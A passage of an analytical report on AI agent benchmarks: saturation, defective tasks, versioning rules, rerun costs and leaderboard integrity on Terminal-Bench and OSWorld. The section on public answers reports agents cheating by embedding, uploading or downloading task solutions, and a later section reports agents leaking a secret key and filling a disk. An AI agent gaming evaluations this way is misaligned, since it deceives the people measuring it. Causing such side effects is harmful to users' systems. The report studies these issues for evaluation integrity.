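| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
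| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7, and the range across all six models grew from 9.2 points to 19.5.

Lower scores don't explain this by themselves. Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on the old version and 21.1% on the new one, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both. But an agent can average 79% either because its result on every task is uncertain or because it always passes about four-fifths of the tasks and never passes the rest. In the second case, the tasks provide almost no information about small differences in ability. The maintainers say many of the older tasks had become saturated.

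The wider gap on version 3.0 is still not conclusive. If the two scores were independent, it would be 1.7 times its task-sampling error, compared with 0.8 times on version 2.1. Fable 5 would probably lead again on another 74 tasks of the same kind.

### Hard, long or broken?

Agents complete fewer of the longest tasks. The table groups completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 by how long annotators expected a skilled person to take.

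| Expected human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's results suggest that many failures come from particular demands that short tasks also contain, rather than from length alone, though the samples are small. It completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same chance of a fatal mistake, it would complete at most 0.24², or about 6%, of tasks at least twice as long, but it completed 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. The zeros in the last row don't prove that agents can't do those tasks, because an agent with a 16% chance on each would still fail all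 17 about one time in twenty.

Limits on the number of turns make long tasks harder for some agents. Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks with 150 turns, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. When the team reviewed the attempts with 500 turns, they found that running out of turns or time had substantially limited 26 of Opus 4.7's 108 attempts, but only one of GPT-5.5's.

People and agents also find different tasks hard. XLANG Lab counted a task as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes. The published percentages are consistent with there being nine such tasks, one of them easy for agents and four hard. But 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were also hard for agents.

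Every agent the team examined had trouble with hidden and changing information. Scores were lowest on tasks that required finding unstated facts, keeping track of many items, resolving contradictions or noticing updates. In one task, the agent has to buy tickets for two adjacent concert seats. The seats look adjacent in a screenshot, but the page's code shows that they aren't, so a longer budget won't help an agent that never checks the code.

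Tasks that require precise placement or geometry are harder than average for some agents but not for others. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% on these tasks, slightly above its overall average, while Opus 4.7 had 43.9%, well below its own. In a computer-aided design task, agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a plausible bracket, but its geometry was wrong.

In six tasks, the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, for example because a pop-up keeps moving. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes some of them as "structurally impossible" for agents that work from screenshots. A person can easily close the pop-up, so these tasks don't lower the highest score that correct work can earn. But a harness with continuous video could make up to 5.6 points available at once, without a better model. An agent may also get around the problem with code, and the team's example of an agent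 bypassing the visible interface comes from the moving pop-up task.

Some tasks look hard only because they are defective. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 coding problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If correct solutions can't pass them, the highest fair score is about 84%.

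Some defects make tasks easier instead of lowering the highest possible score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports an audit of another coding benchmark, in which an automated check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Some of the flagged tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. A low score is evidence of difficulty only if people can complete the tasks from the same instructions and pass the same graders.

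### How long do benchmarks last?

Most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two, according to a speaker on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* podcast. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, but it fits OSWorld, which lasted two years.

The broadest study, by Akhtar and colleagues, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They use the term stagnation when the top models are just as close together but well below the ceiling, because the scores of better models may spread out again.

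Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a benchmark of *n* tasks:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the five models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The age trend was not statistically significant, and many benchmarks evidently saturate early.

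The five highest verified scores on OSWorld, from 90.2% down to 82.8%, give an index of 0.64, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate. The best scores of the five leading models on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard give 0.24, which is low. But the formula divides by the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so it treats OSWorld's 361 tasks as if they were 19. Dividing by the full number would bring OSWorld's index almost to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging whether one is saturated.

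The study also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, but part of this effect is built into the index, since a larger *n* lowers it even when the scores are identical. Private test sets offered no clear protection, though this finding is based on only four benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is more encouraging for projects like OSWorld 2.0.

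A benchmark can still separate models after it has become easier than its designers intended. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions about Taiwan chosen so that models would score between 46.9% and 74.6%, calibrated on models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored above that range. The paper estimates that the calibration lasted about six weeks, but scores still ranged from zero to 91.6%.

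*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also scores a benchmark's ability to separate models and its resistance to saturation separately. It gives BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, 0.80 for separating models but only 0.33 for resisting saturation.

Past scores are a poor guide to when scores on a benchmark will level off. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the record scores on five text benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 92% fitted much better than a straight line. For two mathematics benchmarks, a straight line fitted best. The best curve for HumanEval, a coding test, levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Each fit used only seven to ten data points.

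### Does a low starting score buy time?

Akhtar and colleagues didn't include the launch score among their predictors, but a few benchmarks allow a rough test of its effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives a launch score of 33.2% for GPT-4o. About 13 months later, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement said that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% with Gemini 3.1.

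Converting each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), makes these rises easier to compare. In the Rasch model, log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, so if ability grows steadily, log-odds rise by the same amount every month. The model fits a whole benchmark only roughly, because the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Months | Log-odds gained per month |
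|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, from launch | 12.2% | 60.8% | 16 | 0.15 |
| OSWorld, from August 2025 | 60.8% | 90.2% | 12 | 0.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 44.7% | about 13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | over 70% | 13 | at least 0.12 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | over 45% | 2.2 | at least 0.5 |

Scores on the three older benchmarks rose at similar speeds, although they started at different levels. If the log-odds of success rose by 0.15 per month, a benchmark that starts at 12% would reach 85% after about 25 months, and one that starts at 33% would do so after about 16. The lower start would add about nine months.

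OSWorld 2.0 doesn't fit this pattern. It started at 20.6%, between the starting scores of OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but its score rose more than three times as fast. At that rate, it would reach 85% about six months after release. The initial jump may exaggerate the rate, because the June paper didn't test the strongest model available. Models may also be improving faster than in 2024, and all-or-nothing scoring can turn modest progress into many more completed tasks. There are too few benchmarks to separate these causes, but the launch score alone would have given a poor forecast.

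Starting extremely low makes a benchmark last longer, but for much of the added time it can hardly rank agents. By the same arithmetic, at 0.15 per month, a benchmark that starts at 1% would last about 16 months longer than one that starts at 10%. The best score would take 11 of those months to rise from 1% to 5%. With 100 tasks, the best agent would complete only one to five of them during that time.

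## What keeps a hard benchmark useful after release?

A hard benchmark stays useful after release if its maintainers can fix mistakes without making old scores meaningless, agents can't look up the answers, outsiders can afford to rerun it, and its score still reflects the skill it is meant to measure. Most of the evidence on repairs and leaked answers comes from Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, because its maintainers have documented both in detail.

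### Repairs and old scores

XLANG Lab repairs OSWorld's tasks but keeps the benchmark's name. Epoch AI objects that this makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even though no agent has improved. Epoch AI praises the effort to correct errors but calls continual editing "highly atypical" for a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. XLANG Lab labeled the 2025 release "Verified", which might have helped readers tell the versions apart, but many people still write just "OSWorld".

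Leaving the errors unfixed would also have spoiled comparisons. XLANG Lab found that some testers were already using their own altered tasks, and websites would have kept changing. The weakness of repairing a benchmark in place is that readers can't tell which version produced a score or whether an old score is still valid.

*Continuous Benchmarks* (2026), from the Terminal-Bench team, argues that benchmarks are software and need the same upkeep. The median task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can tell at a glance whether it is correct. The team therefore wants to release tasks early, fix them often, and give each one a three-part version number, such as 4.0.0. The part that increases would indicate what testers should do with their old results.

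| Part of the number | What the maintainers changed | What testers do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Something that shouldn't affect scores, such as documentation | Reuse them |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Regrade the saved work |
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | The instruction, files, tools, memory or time limit | Rerun the agents |

Terminal-Bench's version number goes up by the largest change to any of its tasks, and each leaderboard covers only one version. Runs can be regraded because, since version 3.0, the benchmark has saved the agent's finished files and graded them in a separate container.

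Under these rules, a corrected OSWorld grader would call for regrading, and a rewritten instruction would call for a rerun.

### Upgrading a leaderboard

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and its leaderboard lists 20 agents that each attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. The maintainers then publish an update.

| Tasks | Change | Attempts | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|---|
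| 6 | None | 600 | Reuse |
| 1 | Corrected documentation | 100 | Reuse |
| 1 | A less strict grader | 100 | Regrade |
| 1 | More memory | 100 | Rerun |
| 1 | A new task in place of a saturated one | 100 | Run for the first time |

The testers need 200 new attempts instead of 1,000. At $10 per attempt, the upgrade costs $2,000 rather than $10,000. The benchmark's version goes from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 because two of the changes need new runs.

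If a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can run it on the two tasks that need new attempts, so its result has to stay on the old leaderboard. The reused attempts may also be months older than the new ones, and the company hosting a model may have changed it in the meantime.

Maintainers can also misjudge whether a change affects results. When the Terminal-Bench team pins a self-updating software package to one version, it lets testers reuse old results. Pinning makes the task more reproducible, but an agent may find the pinned version easier or harder to use than the earlier one. Rerunning a small sample of the reused attempts would reveal any large effect.

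### What changed in Terminal-Bench 4.0

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, was a larger update. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Two were saturated, two were refused by models, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team couldn't resolve. The team fixed 19 other tasks and added none, leaving 66.

The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit and adjusted the memory and processing power. These changes affected agents' working conditions throughout the benchmark, so the team could not carry over old results and had to do a full rerun. The version rules save money on small repairs but not on an update like this one.

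The team counts a task as saturated only if every size of model in every family of the latest generation completes it in all five attempts. With eight models, that is 40 successes out of 40. If each model had a 95% chance of success on every attempt, the task would meet this standard only about 13% of the time. The benchmark therefore keeps many tasks that the leading models nearly always complete. These tasks may still separate large models from small ones, but they contribute little to the ranking of the leading models.

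Removing saturated tasks also lowers scores. If an agent completed 34.4% of 74 tasks, removing two that it always passed would lower its score to 32.6% of the remaining 72. Removing tasks that no agent can pass raises scores.

Some of the faults were found only after the tasks had passed every planned check. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes testing whether the hardest tasks were possible. Most were, but a few were impossible because the grader did not match the instructions or the time limit was too short. Scores alone cannot distinguish such tasks from very hard ones. Bauer also ran the reference solutions many times, in parallel and back to back, which uncovered failures that a single run would have missed.

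### Can a changing test show progress?

A changing test can show progress only if someone measures how much the changes to the test affected the scores. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026, the best agent completed 34.4% of its tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%. The apparent gain is 30.4 points, but both the agents and the test changed. Seven of the eight models in the 3.0 launch results also have scores on version 4.0.

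| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.8% | 12.4% | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |

On version 4.0, the best of these older models, Fable 5, scores 44.5%. The best score on the same test has therefore risen by 20.3 points. The other ten points, a third of the apparent gain, came from the new version. Adding a fixed number of points to every old score wouldn't correct for this, because the models' scores changed by different amounts. Chance probably explains most of the smaller changes. Grok 4.5's harness also changed.

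This method links two versions through agents that have attempted both. Designers of school and university tests often link versions through shared questions instead, and benchmark maintainers could do the same with shared tasks. They would fit the Rasch model, described earlier, to each version's results separately. Each fit has its own zero point, for example the average ability of the agents tested. If the newer agents are better, the same tasks will look easier in the newer fit. The difference gives the correction:

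shift = average difficulty of the shared tasks on the old scale − their average difficulty on the new scale

Suppose the shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, so adding 0.8 converts a new score to the old scale. An agent with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale then has an ability of 1.8 on the old scale. If the best old agent had an ability of 1.2, the new agent's ability is 0.6 higher. On a task that the old agent completed half the time, the new agent would succeed about 65% of the time.

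Tasks shared by two versions of a benchmark allow a fair comparison between the versions only if nothing about those tasks has changed. If their solutions have leaked, newer agents will seem to have improved more than they have. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 of Terminal-Bench share 66 tasks, but the time limit and resource settings changed, so even tasks with the same instructions and graders may have become easier. In this case, rerunning older agents on the new version gives a better comparison. Maintainers who plan several versions could keep a few sound tasks unchanged and rerun two or three old agents each time, as long as the models remain available.

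### Public answers and private tasks

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, but it also lets agents and their developers find the answers. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes three cases. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the tests for each task during its setup, which the company said was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its instruction file.

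The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard and changed the scores of the affected ForgeCode attempts to zero. It now requires a record of every successful attempt and has announced that a model will check these records for solutions the agent looked up. This check can catch an agent that visits a page with the answer, but it is less likely to catch one that learned the answer in training, since that may leave no trace in the record.

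OSWorld is open to the same kind of cheating. Its tasks and reference files are public, and its virtual machines have internet access, so an agent could download the finished file that the grader checks its work against. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as medium but isn't aware of any agent that has done this.

Blocking the internet would prevent agents from looking up answers during the test, but it would take away a tool they ordinarily have. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the web open and tells agents not to look for solutions to its tasks. The Terminal-Bench team found this "surprisingly effective", but it still removed two tasks from the next version because their solutions were public.

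To keep tasks out of training data, the maintainers also mark them with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and filter them out. This works only if developers use the filter and people who copy a task also copy the string. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI concluded that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected what models had seen in training.

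Private tasks are harder to leak. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that they saturate more slowly than public ones, but secrecy may still prevent cheating, since scores on a private test can also reach the ceiling because agents have become better at the work. Private desktop tasks aren't entirely private, because the harness sends the instruction and screenshots to the model, and the company that hosts the model may be able to see them.

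The main drawback of keeping a benchmark's tasks private is that fewer people can find mistakes. Many of the roughly 300 problem reports on OSWorld came from outside groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. Epoch AI could estimate that 10% of the tasks were faulty because it could read them. If the tasks had been private, OSWorld's maintainers would have had to find all these errors themselves, and readers would have had to trust that they had.

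Designers can keep some of a benchmark's tasks private and compare scores on the public and private tasks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest hidden subsets that the maintainers replace from time to time. If an agent does much better on public tasks than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some answers. But this comparison needs a large benchmark. If the designers split 108 tasks in half and an agent completes about 50% of the tasks, chance alone will produce a gap of 19 percentage points or more between the halves about one time in twenty, so a moderate leak could easily go unnoticed.

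XLANG Lab published the tasks, websites and recorded agent runs for OSWorld 2.0. This helps outsiders study failures, but every successful run also shows how to complete a task. *OSWORLD 2.0* acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit features specific to the benchmark.

### The price of a rerun

Longer tasks leave more room for improvement but make results more expensive to check. The table is based on costs per task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. MiniMax M3 took one action per turn, while the other agents could take several.

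| Agent | Completed | Cost per task | One full run | Five full runs | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $7,800 | $39,100 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $3,600 | $18,100 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $2,800 | $13,800 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $260 | $1,300 | $52 |

Small differences cost even more to confirm. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.1 points, as estimated earlier for this benchmark, detecting a five-point difference takes three runs of each agent. At Opus 4.8's price, those six runs would cost about $47,000. Detecting a two-point difference takes 18 runs of each agent, or about $281,000. Few universities could pay that to check one claim, so only the developers tend to measure scores on a costly benchmark.

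The models with the highest scores also wrote the most tokens. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks and wrote about 37,000 tokens per task. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% with four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.5% with six times as many. Each percentage point above GPT-5.5's score took 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task, about ten times as many as each of the first 14 points.

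Faulty tasks waste some of this money. For the tasks that changed between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts went on work that the repaired version showed to be solvable. Fixing tasks before an expensive run is therefore cheaper than fixing them afterwards.

The cost of running a benchmark can fall quickly. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% at a cost of $3,300, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released less than four weeks later, got the same score for $600. The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. But a cheaper model doesn't help someone check a published result, because they have to run the same model the developer ran.

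Testers can save money by running only some of the tasks. Running Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks would cost about $2,200 instead of $7,800, but the task-sampling error on a score of 20.6% would nearly double, from 3.9 points to 7.4. The smaller set might also miss rare kinds of task. Only six of the 108 require the agent to ask the user for missing information, and a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

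Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 50 OSWorld tasks to match earlier agents' overall results, which can reduce these problems. This works well for agents with strengths similar to those of the earlier ones, but a new agent may be strong on the tasks they left out. Picking short tasks saves the most money but removes the long work that OSWorld 2.0 was built to test. A cheap subset is better suited to daily development, with an occasional full run to confirm important claims.

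### Do agents still need the graphical interface?

A high OSWorld score doesn't prove that an agent is good with windows, menus and a mouse. By Epoch AI's count, 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and code can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. One of the terminal tasks explicitly requires the agent to close a frozen program from the command line, and another is to install an extension, which takes a single command. In the second group, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short Python script also works.

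Agents sometimes write code instead of working through the screen, even when their harness has no special coding tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to build a table of contact details that was meant to be in Excel. On the official leaderboard, agents with coding tools scored considerably higher than those that only used the screen.

A large gain could therefore come from better programming alone. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on the 45% of tasks that are largely scriptable and stays the same on the rest. Its overall score will rise by about 20 points, although it has become no better at using a graphical interface.

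This matters more to someone whose work depends on a program that an agent can't easily control with code than to someone who only wants the finished spreadsheet. Command lines and scripts are part of using a computer, and Epoch AI considers tasks that involve them appropriate for a broad benchmark.

OSWorld 2.0 puts more weight on the graphical interface, but agents still often avoid it. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted 37% to these methods and 37% to the graphical interface. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 combined attempts.

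These shortcuts sometimes failed. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. In a presentation task, it replaced the required animation effect with a series of still images. So the graders do catch some of the errors caused by avoiding the interface.

Testers can separate an agent's coding skill from its skill with graphical interfaces by running it twice, once with code and once with only the mouse, keyboard and screen. In the second run, they would also have to stop it from opening a terminal on the desktop. The difference between the two scores would show how much the agent relies on code. Alternatively, testers could label each task as scriptable or graphical and report the two sets of results separately, which requires no extra runs.

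### Does a higher score mean more useful work?

Nobody has shown how much useful work a given OSWorld score predicts. *OSWORLD 2.0* matches its tasks to occupations and weights them by total wages. Preparing documents has the largest share, at about 24%, followed by work on software and databases at 18% and the analysis of finances and operations at 16%. The benchmark evidently covers work people are paid to do, but the matching doesn't show that an agent that completes 45% of the tasks could do 45% of the work in those occupations, or that employers would accept the results.

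Completing a task can also cause damage that the score doesn't reflect. While publishing a project on a code-sharing site, one agent exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio onto a machine with about 398 megabytes free. The OSWorld 2.0 team checks for such side effects on some tasks and reports them separately. An employer would want to know about them before giving an agent access to real files.

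Models with similar scores on one benchmark can score very differently on another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.2% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Snorkel AI lists them at 68.1% and 40.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses tasks from researchers' own work. Fable's safeguards on biology may explain part of that gap. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Astra scored 15.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 7.9%, a difference of eight tasks out of 101. Astra's score fell to 7.9% when the testers ran it in ChatGPT instead of Codex.

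These three benchmarks suggest that one score is a weak guide to how two agents will compare on a particular job, though none of them tests desktop use. Computer Agent Arena, where people set tasks and judged how well agents did them, is closer to real use, and its results reversed one of OSWorld's rankings. A better test would give office workers several agents with known benchmark scores for a few weeks, then measure how much of the agents' work they accepted and how long they spent correcting the rest. If the agents with higher scores saved more time, that would be good evidence that the benchmark predicts useful work.

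### Who has a reason to maintain a benchmark?

The people best placed to fix a benchmark often have little reason to. Terminal-Bench's proposal notes that maintainers want AI companies to adopt their benchmark, so they are reluctant to advertise its flaws. Developers want to compare new models with old ones, and each new version of the benchmark makes that harder. XLANG Lab says that most people who find errors don't report them, because they gain nothing from doing so.

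The reports of grading errors that benchmark maintainers receive may be one-sided. AI companies have a strong reason to complain when a grader rejects their agent's correct work, and less reason when it accepts a mistake. If maintainers rely only on these reports, their repairs will tend to raise scores. They can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of both successes and failures.

XLANG Lab advises future designers to budget far more time and staff for upkeep, and to monitor tasks continuously instead of waiting for complaints. It also recommends keeping a central place to run agents while still letting people run the benchmark themselves.

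This work needs funding. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the runs for the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai have models on that leaderboard, which is a conflict of interest, although the team repairs tasks in public and says which ones it has changed. Snorkel AI, which supports both Terminal-Bench and OSWorld 2.0, raised its commitment to open benchmarks from $3 million to $30 million in October 2026. It also sells data to AI developers, so it isn't a disinterested funder either.

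Wide adoption makes upkeep more worthwhile, because each repair benefits more people and there are more old results to compare against. It might also shorten a benchmark's useful life, since more developers would train their models to do well on it. Akhtar and colleagues found that text benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the link was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the benchmarks' age. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to replace a benchmark that still distinguishes stronger agents from weaker ones.

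### What can a saturated benchmark still do?

A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best agents by their success rates, but it can still show when an update has made an agent worse. Suppose an agent usually completes 325 of 361 tasks. After an update, it fails 12 tasks it had completed before and completes two it had failed. McNemar's test gives a χ² of 7.1, which is strong evidence that the update made the agent worse, provided the changes aren't just in flaky tasks, whose results usually vary between runs. The same damage would be harder to detect on a benchmark where the agent rarely succeeds, because it would have few successes to lose.

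Repeated attempts can also distinguish agents with the same score, because pass^*k* is higher for an agent that always fails the same tasks than for one that fails at random. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would much prefer the first, because its failures are predictable.

Once several agents complete nearly all the tasks, testers can also compare how much money, time and computing power each one needs. Cheaper and smaller models may still have plenty of room to improve on the old tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for example, scored only 31.3% on OSWorld in the *CURA* results, so testers can still use the benchmark to rank models of that size.

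Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may also mean that models have mastered a skill, if the benchmark is sound and the skill it tests is clearly defined. Epoch AI takes saturation on OSWorld to mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in common Linux programs. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. After retiring one from the main leaderboard, maintainers can still run it to check new versions of an agent.
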